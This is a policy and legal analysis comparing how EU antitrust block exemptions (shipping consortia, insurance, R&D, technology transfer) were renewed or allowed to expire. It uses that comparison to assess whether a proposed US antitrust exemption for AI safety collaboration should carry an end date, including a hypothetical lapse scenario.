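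A 1986 exemption in European law let shipping carriers fix prices. It ended only when the Council repealed it, with effect from October 2008. The Commission's 1995 exemption for consortia was narrower. By 2009, it excluded price fixing and dividing up customers, and it let carriers cut capacity only in response to changes in supply and demand. Members had to be free to leave at six months' notice, or 12 months' for a highly integrated consortium. Their combined market share could not exceed 30 percent.

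That limit applied to each consortium separately, so linked carriers could together exceed it. Suppose carriers A, B and C have 12, 15 and 10 percent of a route. A consortium of A and B has 27 percent and one of A and C has 22 percent, so both qualify, although the three carriers together have 37 percent. In 2008 the Commission proposed counting the shares of all linked carriers, but it settled for a power to withdraw the exemption where such links harmed competition. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Commission Regulation (EC) N° 906/2009* (2023) found that no consortium would have qualified in 2020 under the original proposal.

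### Five renewals

The Commission renewed the exemption in 2000, 2005, 2009, 2014 and 2020. The last two renewals changed only the end date. In 2020 it renewed the exemption for four years instead of the usual five because the market was changing, according to Splash247's *EU puts a stop to antitrust exemption for liner shipping consortia*.

According to the 2023 evaluation, the Commission assumed in its earlier reviews that exempted consortia helped customers, and looked only for signs that this was no longer true. In 2019 it found that costs and prices per container had both fallen by about 30 percent since 2014 while service had remained stable, and it saw no reason to change its view. But prices could have fallen simply because there were too many ships. The reviewers also did not know how many consortia the exemption covered, and estimated between 9 and 29 out of about 64.

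Then the pandemic disrupted shipping. Prices for immediate shipment reached a record in early 2022, carriers made record profits, and ships ran late or skipped ports. The Commission could no longer infer benefits from falling prices, so it had to look for direct evidence.

### What the Commission asked in 2022

The evaluation began in July 2022, 21 months before the exemption was due to expire. The Commission held an eight-week public call for evidence and received 53 submissions. It sent 69 questionnaires to carriers, their customers and ports, and got 32 replies. It also hired a firm of transport economists to collect data.

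Its questions about how many consortia the exemption covered and who belonged to them were especially useful. About 43 consortia served EU ports in 2020. Only 13 stayed under the 30 percent limit on every route. In 11 of those, a large carrier also belonged to a consortium above the limit on the same route, so the carrier had to self-assess anyway. The other two ran between northern Europe and West Africa, and a larger carrier later bought smaller lines that belonged to them.

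Every consortium serving the EU included at least one of the world's five largest carriers, even though the main argument for the exemption had been that it helped small and medium-sized carriers compete with the largest ones.

Carriers praised the exemption for its clarity, but their answers showed that they disagreed about what counted as a consortium and how to define a route. Some did not know how much cargo their partners carried, which they needed to check the 30 percent limit. None named the exemption as a factor in deciding whether to join a consortium, even though they wanted the Commission to renew it. This is strong evidence that the exemption made little difference to the carriers that replied.

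The evaluation is weaker evidence about small carriers. Only 13 carriers answered the questionnaire, and eight of them belonged to one of the three global alliances. The smaller carriers that replied either had not checked their consortia against competition law or had used the exemption only as a guide, because they were over the limit.

### Shippers against carriers

Of the 33 customers who answered the public call, 24 opposed renewal, arguing that extending the exemption in 2020 had contributed to worse service and much higher prices. The other nine, including the European consumer organization BEUC, would have accepted renewal with changes, such as requiring consortia to improve service and pass on their savings.

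Carriers blamed the pandemic and congested ports, and said that 2020–2022 was too unusual to judge consortia by. One of the two statistical studies they submitted was meant to show that consortia helped customers in normal times, but consortia were so common that the study had no routes without them for comparison. It also found that more freight passed through a port after an alliance began calling there. But alliances choose ports where they expect more freight, so the expected growth may have attracted the ships.

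The second study attributed the problems of 2020–2022 to fuel costs, demand and COVID-19 cases rather than consortia. The Commission reran the carriers' models and found that none of these factors clearly tracked freight rates. Rates also did not tend to return to a stable level. When data drift like this, a statistical test can easily find relationships that do not exist, and the Commission considered the analysis largely invalid.

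The customers' evidence was not much better. One said that independent carriers had charged less than consortia for shipping from Asia to Europe in 2021 and 2022, while another said that rates were generally the same. They also disagreed about whether independent carriers or consortia were more reliable.

The European Commission's *Expiry of Commission Regulation (EC) No 906/2009* (October 10, 2023) recommended letting the exemption for consortia expire on April 25, 2024, and the Commission did so. The Commission needed a "sufficient degree of certainty" that consortia had helped customers, and it found too little evidence that they had. It did not find that exempted consortia had caused the crisis.

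Inconclusive evidence had the opposite effect in Washington, where supporters of the college aid exemption cited GAO's study as a reason to renew it. Whether an exemption is renewed can therefore depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on the quality of the study.

The finding that the exemption covered few consortia and hardly any small carriers was a good reason to end it, with or without the pandemic. But high prices seem to have made the Commission look more closely. According to the evaluation, doubts about what the exemption allowed had arguably existed before 2020 but had not seemed critical while prices were low.

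### What carriers did next

The end of the exemption did not ban consortia. The Commission told carriers to assess their own agreements under the general guidelines and offered no new guidance for shipping, according to the questions and answers reproduced in EUbusiness' *Consortia Block Exemption Regulation* (2023). Maersk's *European Commission decision not to extend the CBER* (2023) told customers that the company would check its smaller agreements before April 2024 and expected them to continue. Nothing would change for agreements above a 30 percent market share.

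In February 2024, two months before the exemption expired, the four members of the Ocean Alliance extended their agreement to March 31, 2032 (Wackett, 2024, *Ocean Alliance Carriers Squash Defector Rumors with Extension Until 2032*). The extension committed them for about eight years, longer than any term of the exemption. In January 2024, Maersk and the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd had agreed to pool about 290 ships from February 2025 in a partnership called Gemini (Multimodal, *Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd are entering into an operational cooperation*). By April 2025 there were three large alliances, and MSC, the largest carrier, sailed mostly alone (PierNext, 2025). MSC and Maersk had announced the end of their own alliance in January 2023, before the Commission's decision, and Maersk said that regulators had nothing to do with the split.

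These deals show that big companies will make long commitments without a block exemption. They are weaker evidence of what happens when companies lose one, because the three global alliances of the time were all above the 30 percent limit and had never been exempt. A better test would be how many of the 13 exempted consortia continued after April 2024, and whether any small carriers left them.

Some of the 13 may still have a safe harbor. Demetriou and Barrett, in *Replacement of CBER by SBER*, note that the Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority both pointed carriers to the general exemption for *specialization agreements*, which covers joint production in any industry. Its market share limit is lower, at 20 percent. The British authority had proposed in January 2023 to replace the shipping exemption with a new British one but later decided against it.

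The World Shipping Council, the carriers' main lobby, had conceded that expiry would not make consortia unlawful in the EU. Its *CBER Briefing* (2023) expressed more concern about countries that might copy the decision but had no equivalent of self-assessment. In those countries, losing a block exemption could have "more dire consequences".

### Insurance and joint research

The insurance exemption had already ended in 2017. It let insurers compile joint statistics and jointly cover certain risks. A small insurer that sees only a few factory fires a year can't estimate the chance of one well, so pooled figures help it set a sensible price. But insurers that share figures might also charge similar prices.

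Insurers had had the exemption since 1993, and the Commission questioned it at each review (Simmons & Simmons' *Insurance Block Exemption Regulation expired* (2017)). Its scope shrank over time. In March 2016 the Commission's preliminary view was that it was "no longer necessary to maintain sector-specific block exemptions in this field" (RPC's *The Insurance Block Exemption*). The European Commission (2016) ordered two more studies before deciding, one of them on how different ways of sharing risks affected the market. That December it confirmed that the exemption would lapse. Insurers could keep cooperating if they self-assessed, and the Commission promised to monitor the effects and consider more guidance if expiry caused legal uncertainty (William Fry's *European Commission Confirms Insurance Block Exemption Regulation to Lapse* (2017)).

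The European Commission renewed the exemption for joint research and development after a review. The exemption lets companies, including rivals, work together on products such as a new battery. An evaluation in May 2021 found that the research and specialization exemptions had been valuable to businesses but needed changes, according to *EU Horizontal Rules Under Review* (MacLennan, Sakellariou-Witt and colleagues, 2021). The old research rules were due to expire at the end of 2022. The Commission extended them by six months to finish its work, then replaced them with rules that run until June 30, 2035. Companies had two years to adapt existing agreements.

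The different outcomes make sense. Insurers could rely on general guidelines about sharing information instead, and the Commission had come to prefer general principles to rules for one industry. The research exemption is itself a general rule, so ending it would have left companies in every industry without that safe harbor. Even so, the Commission prolonged an exemption specific to the motor trade in 2023, as its *Annexes to COM(2024)115* (2024) record.

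### Technology licenses

The exemption for technology transfer agreements was due to expire on April 30, 2026. It covers licenses for patents, know-how and software. For example, a chip designer might let a rival use its patent in cars but not in phones. That restriction limits competition, but without it the designer might refuse to license the patent.

The Commission consulted the public in 2023 and published its evaluation of the Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation in November 2024. It found that licensing can encourage innovation and spread technology but can also make collusion easier or weaken companies' incentive to innovate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on evaluation of Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation*. The Commission adopted a new version of the regulation on April 16, 2026, two weeks before the old one expired (European Commission's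 *Technology licensing agreements*). The new version runs until April 30, 2038.

Data is one of the main additions. Companies now license data, such as readings from factory machines, as well as inventions. The new rules have express provisions on data licensing (Enaux, *EU Commission updates antitrust framework for technology transfer agreements*). Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, said the aim was to help technology, "including data", circulate more widely (Lewis Silkin, *Changes to the new Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation*, 2026).

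The Commission also addressed *licensing negotiation groups*, in which companies that need the same patents bargain with the owner together. They might get a fairer price, but they might also act as a cartel of buyers. The Commission left these groups outside the exemption and gave them detailed guidance instead, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU updates Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation for fast-changing digital economy* (2026). It also set new requirements for technology pools, in which several owners license their patents as a package. Companies whose market share grows past the limit now get more time before they lose the exemption, which is useful in a market where a successful product can double its share within a year.

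Agreements made on or after May 1, 2026, must comply with the new rules immediately, while those already in force that met the old rules have until April 30, 2027 (Ashurst's *EU & UK technology licensing rules*). Britain brought in its own version on May 1, 2026, with the same transition period, although its regulator was still consulting on the guidance.

| Exemption | Decision | Old rules expired | Time between | Result |
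|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | December 13, 2016 | March 31, 2017 | 15 weeks | Ended |
| Research and development | June 1, 2023 | June 30, 2023 | 4 weeks | Renewed to 2035 |
| Shipping consortia | October 10, 2023 | April 25, 2024 | 28 weeks | Ended |
| Technology transfer | April 16, 2026 | April 30, 2026 | 2 weeks | Renewed to 2038 |

Companies about to lose an exemption had months to prepare. When the Commission rewrote an exemption instead, companies had seen drafts but got the final text only weeks before it took effect. Transition periods made up for much of this short notice, but only for existing agreements.

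### Is this the best model of expiry?

Of the systems with a track record, the European one comes closest to what the Antitrust Modernization Commission wanted. Officials publish evidence before they decide, and an exemption's supporters carry the burden of proof. In all four cases in the table, companies knew the outcome before the deadline. Unrelated political disputes delayed none of these decisions, whereas one did delay the decision on CISA 2015.

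Ocean shipping also allows a rare comparison with a permanent exemption, because the American exemption for ocean carriers has no end date. The Antitrust Modernization Commission criticized that exemption. The *Department of Justice Comment on Gemini Cooperation Agreement* repeats the department's longstanding objection to it and warns that the Gemini partnership poses a serious risk to competition. The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean carriers, let Gemini take effect in September 2024 despite its own concerns (The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and Hapag Update on New Cooperation After FMC Lets it Proceed* (2024)). Both the European and American exemptions had critics for years, but only Europe ended its exemption. Supporters of expiry dates would predict this result, but one industry can't prove that the end date made the difference, because the European exemption was also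 narrower and an agency could end it without a vote in a legislature.

The most serious complaint is that renewal was nearly automatic for a long time. The shipping exemption lasted 29 years and the insurance exemption 24. The Commission had to review the shipping exemption about every five years, but it assumed the exemption was justified instead of testing whether it was. The newer 12-year terms may also be too long for fast-moving technology. The 2014 licensing rules had no express provisions on data, and the Commission didn't replace them until 2026. The new rules may be just as outdated well before 2038. The Commission can revise its guidelines sooner, but guidelines give companies less certainty than an exemption does.

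Evaluations also take a lot of work and may draw few responses. The European Commission (2023) received only 18 replies to its survey on technology licensing, although such licensing affects companies in many industries. The shipping evaluation took 15 months, and its statistical analysis was largely inconclusive. Its best evidence came from counting the consortia and checking who belonged to them. The Commission could have gathered this evidence years earlier and with much less work if it had required consortia to register when they used the exemption.

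Self-assessment is a heavier burden for small companies, which may not have a competition lawyer. The Commission has been able to issue informal guidance letters on new questions since 2004, but it apparently issued none until 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*. In the shipping evaluation, the carriers that reported compliance costs called them marginal, but nearly half could not give a figure.

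Congress could copy the European evaluations more easily than the legal protection that remains after an exemption ends. A European company that loses its exemption can still argue that its agreement meets the four conditions, and if it loses, its customers can recover their losses but not triple damages. An American company whose agreement is illegal per se has no such defense and can owe triple damages. The Commission could reasonably end the shipping exemption on inconclusive evidence because useful consortia could continue without it. If Congress used the same test for an agreement that depended entirely on its exemption, a lack of evidence could end the cooperation as well as the exemption.

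## How long proposed AI safety exemptions would last

The leading proposal for an AI safety exemption has no end date. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day. The bill takes much of its design from CISA 2015 but leaves out the sunset clause, so the exemption would last until Congress repealed it.

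### What the bill would protect, and until when

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would protect AI developers that exchange information or help each other deal with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It would also protect agreements between them to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if the developers first notified the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing.

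The bill lists six risks: theft or distillation of AI by countries such as China, help with building biological and other weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, AI that people can no longer control, AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to those dangers, and models vulnerable to break-ins.

Under this bill, Alder could warn Birch about its dangerous test results without telling the government. To hold back their models together, the two companies would have to send a notice describing the specific risk and "the scope of the proposed restriction", but the bill does not expressly require them to state how long the restriction would last. They would not need the department's approval, and they would not have to wait for an answer or send a second notice later, so one notice could cover all eight years of their agreement. Under section 708 of the DPA, two officials would have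 to justify the same agreement again after five years.

The House version (H.R. 9914) went to the Judiciary Committee with nine sponsors, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It very probably has no end date either, because *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) announced both versions together and linked to a single text. Neither that announcement nor the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), mentions an end date or explains why there is none.

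### How protection could end without a date

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, delay releasing their models until they can stop the models from helping with biological weapons. If researchers find a reliable safeguard in 2030 and the companies keep delaying, they will struggle to prove that this is still their only purpose. The year-2000 exemption had a similar limit, but Congress also gave it an end date.

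The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement. Companies that had acted in good faith could still lose if the attorney general showed that their plan would probably increase AI security risks overall, but losing on that ground would not expose them to damages for past conduct. Section 708 similarly lets officials end an agreement without removing protection for what companies did under it.

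These checks work only if somebody sues. Customers could, and the college aid case showed that private plaintiffs can find problems that several renewals had missed. But the colleges' group was public, while the bill would keep the companies' notices secret, so a customer might never learn that Alder and Birch had agreed to delay a model.

If Congress added an end date and changed nothing else, secrecy would also leave it with very little evidence for reviewing the exemption. The Justice Department could use the notices "solely" for the bill's injunction provisions, so on a strict reading it could not use them to tell Congress how companies had used the exemption. The bill requires no other reports.

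### The exemption grew, but never gained an end date

The idea began with a narrower proposal in May 2025, when the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, drafted an exemption for exchanging information or assistance about the risks of advanced models. The central provision, quoted in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), has no end date and does not mention agreements to delay a model.

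Latta's June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also protected exchanges of information meant to coordinate a delay. Schiff and Banks filed a very similar amendment in the Senate on July 13, according to the Congressional Record. The July 23 bill also expressly protected the agreements themselves. None of these versions had an end date.

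Each step made regular review more important. An agreement to delay products can harm customers much more than a warning can. The bill's list of practices that remain illegal, including price fixing and boycotts, applies only to information sharing, a limit the sponsors' summary does not mention. Delay agreements would have to pass the exclusive-purpose test instead. That test may be enough, but courts have never applied it to AI companies.

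The July bill also made protection harder to take away, because the attorney general has to win in court to do so. Under Latta's amendment, the exemption would not apply if the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission "determines" that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A new administration could have used that wording to end an agreement's protection, and the wording did not limit the effect to future conduct.

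That change gives companies more certainty, but the July bill also reduces oversight. Latta's amendment required notice to both the FTC and the attorney general, while the July bill leaves out the FTC. The Antitrust Modernization Commission had wanted the FTC to study every exemption before Congress renewed it.

Latta and the two senators first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense policy bill. Attaching it there would not have limited it to one year, because provisions in defense bills can be permanent. For example, their proposals all take their definition of "artificial intelligence" from the defense act for 2019.

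Latta submitted his amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides what members can vote on. He introduced the separate bill five weeks later, which suggests he was not counting on the amendment alone. In the Senate, the Schiff–Banks amendment was left on the table, which meant senators could take it up later. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill. Congress had not passed that bill by early December.

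### A definition borrowed from an expiring law

The proposed exemption is permanent, but it takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" (the term for the companies it protects) from section 102 of CISA 2015, which is due to expire on December 11, 2026. If CISA 2015 expired, a plaintiff might argue that the AI exemption no longer had a working definition of the laws it covered.

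The argument would probably fail. When one statute cites a specific section of another, courts usually read it as adopting that section's text as it stood when Congress passed the new law, so later amendments to the section don't change the new law. The Supreme Court described this rule in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), a case about the immunity of international organizations. By the same logic, the borrowed definition should survive if CISA 2015 expires. The rule is only a presumption, though, and *Jam* itself concerned a general reference rather than a citation to a specific section.

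The rule would be harder to apply if Congress passed the AI exemption after CISA 2015 had lapsed and before it was renewed. The definition would not be in effect that day, so a plaintiff could argue that there was nothing to copy. A judge would still have good reason to use the definition, because Congress plainly meant the citation to have an effect and the words would be easy to find. Congress might also renew CISA 2015 retroactively, as it did in February 2026.

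If a court rejected the borrowed definition, it would probably use the one in the Clayton Act of 1914, which covers only federal laws. CISA 2015's definition also includes state antitrust laws, as far as they are consistent with the federal ones. The Senate bill adds that state laws are "consistent to the extent they do not conflict", apparently to secure protection under state law. Without that protection, Alder and Birch could have a complete defence in a federal antitrust case and still be sued under state law for the same delay, by a state attorney general or by customers.

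This is unlikely, but drafters could rule it out by copying the definition into the bill. The DPA's permanent antitrust defence has the same weakness.

### AI proposals with time limits

Many AI proposals on other subjects include end dates. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

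| Proposal | What it would do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Protect warnings and agreements to delay AI | None in the Senate text |
| Latta amendment | Protect warnings and talks about delays | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Override state laws on developing models | 3 years |
| Great American AI Act draft | Set up a federal AI testing center in law | 3 years |
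| Great American AI Act draft | Extend CISA 2015 | Through fiscal year 2035 |
| SANDBOX Act | Let companies seek waivers from federal rules | 2 years, renewable |

Obernolte and Trahan also cosponsored the House antitrust bill. Trahan had already faced strong objections to overriding state laws, so a time limit may have been an attempt to win over opponents. Customers who might lose from an antitrust exemption are harder to organize than state governments and safety groups, as the Antitrust Modernization Commission observed of exemptions in general. A more principled explanation is that overriding state laws stops states from responding to new dangers, while an antitrust exemption leaves both states and Congress free to regulate AI.

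The three-year limit may have been a concession, but it did not satisfy the critics. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, also opposed the draft's override of state laws but endorsed the antitrust bill, which has no end date.

The draft's other three-year limit applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. The center would license the auditors who check large developers twice a year. If its authority lapsed while the audit requirement continued, nobody could license new auditors. A permanent antitrust exemption could also outlast the center, even though the sponsors expect companies to coordinate through bodies like it. Alder and Birch, for example, might still have antitrust protection for an agreement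 that depended on the center's tests after the center was gone.

On July 23, the day the antitrust bill appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which developed from the June draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the act as a national framework for the risks of advanced AI. The antitrust exemption stayed in a separate bill, so Congress could pass either bill without the other.

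The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would let a company ask officials to waive or change a federal rule for two years at a time. The company would have to ask again to keep the waiver, so officials would have to make regular decisions about individual companies. The waivers would not help with an antitrust lawsuit, because they would cover agency rules and not the Sherman Act.

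### The case for leaving out an end date

Public debate about duration has mostly been about CISA 2015. In November 2025, after the law's first lapse, Senator Mike Rounds said that letting it expire could waste the government's work on finding vulnerabilities, because companies would fear legal trouble for discussing them (CyberScoop, 2025). The AI bill's supporters could make the same argument about discussing dangerous models, though companies did keep sharing information about cyber threats during the lapse.

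Even CNAS, which later argued for a permanent law, urged Congress in March 2026 to use the debate over renewing CISA 2015 to update the law for AI. When it made that argument in May, it granted that supporters of sunsets had "a fair concern" about oversight, but replied that Congress can hold hearings on permanent laws and amend them. It also pointed out that a related law on reporting cyberattacks has no sunset clause.

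Congress can do those things, but it often doesn't, and ACPERA showed that an end date may not make it act sooner. The better argument for permanence is that it removes the risk of losing protection because of an unrelated dispute, as happened to companies that relied on CISA 2015.

Supporters also stress urgency. The Just Security article arguing for the AI bill notes that 20 months passed between federal guidance on sharing cyber threats and the signing of CISA 2015. AI companies may face many dangers in the next 20 months, and existing procedures for getting an agency's opinion often take months. This urgency is a strong reason to pass an exemption soon, but not to make it permanent. Congress could pass a five-year exemption just as quickly, and perhaps more easily, since some skeptics might accept a temporary one.

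Most of the delays the article describes are short. For example, several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model before release, or initially limit a model to trusted customers so that Chinese developers could not copy it immediately. A five-year exemption would protect a 90-day delay as well as a permanent exemption would, except near the end of the five years. The case for a permanent exemption depends on agreements that last for years, which the article does not discuss.

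### The case for an end date

The facts behind the bill are changing quickly. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that openly released models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by six to ten months in 2025, and four to seven months by mid-2026.

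If that gap closed, a delay by American companies would do little to keep dangerous abilities from becoming available. It might increase the danger by giving foreign developers time to move ahead. The attorney general could then ask a court to stop the delay, but nobody would have a duty to check whether the exemption still made sense. An end date would at least make Congress decide whether to renew the exemption, although Congress might extend it again without changes.

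The bill's list of risks could also become outdated. It is fairly broad, but no agency could add a new danger or remove one that had passed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly objected that the AI bill Anthropic circulated in October would never let the Commerce Department set standards for safe models or for the people who evaluate them. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, even though one of Anthropic's founders thought AI might be able to fully improve itself within a year.

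Hashim singles out three sections of Anthropic's draft, which cover evaluators, blocking dangerous models and overriding state laws. None is about antitrust, but the criticism applies to any fixed law on AI, including an exemption. It supports letting an agency revise the list at least as much as it supports setting an end date, because an agency could act before that date.

One of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November preferred guidance to a statute because of the same worry about outdated rules. But Felstead points out that enforcement priorities can shift with a new administration or even within one. Companies that relied on guidance would therefore have no promised period of protection.

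### Putting the time limit on the pause

Felstead's own proposal would put a time limit on the pause but not on the exemption. He suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which has no end date, to allow some output restrictions that reduce AI risks. Companies would have to agree on these restrictions through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process" and tie them to narrowly defined safety triggers.

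This division is sensible because Alder and Birch could count on the law still being in force next year, while customers would know that no pause could continue indefinitely without review. Requiring transparency would also avoid one of the main weaknesses of the July bill, which keeps notices secret. Felstead does not specify how long a pause could last or who would review it, and the limit's effect would depend on those details.

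A fixed time limit could conflict with the purpose of a pause. Felstead describes a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds, which may take three weeks or three years. If the law allowed only six months, Alder and Birch could be free to release their models while both were still failing the test. The law could avoid this by letting them extend the pause after an outside evaluator confirmed the failure. Each extension would also produce evidence that a later Congress would need.

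## What expiry would do to a long AI safety collaboration

Suppose a third developer, Cedar, joins Alder and Birch. On October 1, 2027, a new five-year antitrust exemption takes effect, and the three companies begin a six-year program the same day. They test each other's models for dangerous abilities and share the results. They also agree that if a model fails, its developer will hold it back until its safeguards pass a second test. The exemption covers both the testing and the release limits.

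In August 2032 Cedar's newest model fails because it can coach a novice through making a toxin. Almost everyone in Congress wants to renew the exemption, but a budget fight delays the vote. The exemption expires at the end of September 30 and returns on November 13. This 43-day lapse is about as long as the first lapse of CISA 2015. The program still has more than ten months to run.

### Conduct before the lapse

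If the exemption has a savings clause like the one in CISA 2015, expiry would cause few problems for conduct during the five years before October 2032. Birch could still rely on the exemption if a customer sued in 2034 over a model that Birch held back in 2031. Without a savings clause, Birch would probably win anyway, because courts are reluctant to penalize conduct that was lawful when it took place. But a cautious general counsel would want more assurance than that before approving a long delay.

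Time also removes some of the risk. The U.S. Code's *Limitation of actions* (2024) bars private plaintiffs and state attorneys general from suing for antitrust damages more than four years after the claim arose. By the time the exemption expires, it is generally too late to sue over the program's first year. Claims over conduct in September 2032 stay open until September 2036, so the companies should keep their test records at least that long.

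Plaintiffs sometimes get more time, as the students in the college aid case did. A federal antitrust case also pauses the filing deadline for private suits over the same matter until a year after the case ends.

Birch and Cedar also hold information that Alder's testers gave them before the lapse. A savings clause like the one in CISA 2015 would let Birch keep using Alder's results to repair its own model, which Birch would do alone anyway.

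Commercial knowledge poses a harder problem. Alder knows that Cedar's best model is delayed in testing and will probably miss the holiday season. If Alder raises its prices in October, a plaintiff could cite the increase as evidence that the companies had agreed on more than safety. A savings clause would not protect an agreement on prices, because the exemption never covered one.

### The agreement continues into the gap

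The companies sign nothing new on October 1, but they could still be liable under antitrust law. In *United States v. Kissel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1910) held that a conspiracy in restraint of trade continues as long as the conspirators keep cooperating, until they abandon it or succeed. If the three companies keep Cedar's model off the market in October, they are carrying out an unprotected agreement, even though it was lawful when they signed it.

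They could argue that the savings clause still covers them because the action it protects is signing the agreement in 2027. A plaintiff would reply that holding back a model in October 2032 is a new action. *Kissel* favors the plaintiff, because it treats continuing cooperation as part of the offense. A savings clause like ACPERA's, which covers agreements signed before expiry, would avoid this argument.

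A company cannot leave the agreement just by staying silent. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said that a company can generally show it withdrew from a conspiracy by acting against the conspiracy's aim in a way the other members are likely to notice. Cedar's lawyers might therefore want Cedar to write to Alder and Birch on October 1, suspending the release limits and stating that it will decide alone when to release its model. The letter would reduce Cedar's legal risk by ending the promise that kept a dangerous model off the market.

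Criminal liability lasts longer than civil liability. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges, and Carlton Fields' *Criminal Agreements in Antitrust Prosecutions* explains that the period begins only when the conspiracy is complete. If the companies kept to their release limits throughout the gap, they would argue that any offense ended on November 12, 2032, when the exemption was about to return. Prosecutors would then have until November 2037. A prosecutor might argue that the same agreement continued until September 2033, extending the deadline to 2038, but the renewed exemption would be a good defense.

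Prosecutors would be very unlikely to prosecute a public safety agreement over an accidental lapse. Still, an attorney general who promised in October 2032 not to prosecute could not bind a successor, and the country would hold two presidential elections before the five years ran out.

| | Savings clause for past conduct | Savings clause for agreements signed before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and delays before October 1 | Exemption applies | Exemption applies |
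| Using earlier test results | Exemption applies | Exemption applies |
| Sharing new test results in the gap | Ordinary antitrust law, low risk | Exemption applies |
| Holding back Cedar's model in the gap | Ordinary antitrust law, high risk | Exemption applies |

### Repairing the gap afterwards

Congress can protect conduct that occurred during a lapse if it says so clearly. In 2002 three doctors sued teaching hospitals, medical schools and other organizations, claiming that the system that matches new doctors with hospitals restrained competition for their services. While the suit was pending, Congress passed an exemption for matching programs. The U.S. Code's *Confirmation of antitrust status of graduate medical resident matching programs* (2024) applies the exemption to conduct before, on or after April 10, 2004, and to cases pending on that date.

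The trial judge dismissed the doctors' case that August (Friedman, 2004), and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2006. According to the law firm Horty Springer's *Jung v. Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls*, the appeals court noted that Congress may change the law in ways that affect pending suits. Congress had used similar wording in 1995 and 1997 for charities that offer gift annuities, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

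If Congress changed only the end date, as it did for CISA 2015 in February 2026, the companies would have a good argument that the renewal covered the 43 days. With the 2004 wording, they could ask a court to dismiss any suit that customers had filed in October.

Even the best wording comes too late for a company that has to decide on October 1. If Cedar suspended the release limits on its lawyers' advice and released its model, renewal in November could not undo the release.

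### Private plaintiffs do not need an agency's permission

Even if the Justice Department announced on October 1 that it supported the program and would not sue over the lapse, the companies' customers could still sue.

Customers can act quickly. Subscribers filed the September 2026 suit six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start building confidence in their safety.

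By then, President Trump had rejected the AI companies' calls for regulation, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman doubted their sincerity. But even a friendlier federal government could not have stopped the subscribers, or a state attorney general, from suing.

The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down without an antitrust exemption, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for an exemption. Alder, Birch and Cedar would have such an agreement without an exemption for 43 days. The evidence against them would be much stronger than public statements, because it would include a signed agreement and a record of which models the agreement kept off the market. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and verification, also help prove that an agreement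 exists.

The damages might be fairly small. Suppose the three companies have 10 million American subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that the delay made each subscription worth 5 percent less. Over 43 days, each subscriber would lose about $1.43, or $14 million in total. Trebling raises that to $43 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford. The subscribers would also have to show that Cedar would have released its model in October without the agreement, and Cedar could reply that it would not have released a model that helps people make toxins.

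The companies might worry more about years of litigation and handing over internal documents. Executives would also have to consider the small risk of being criminally charged themselves, which their employer can't take on for them.

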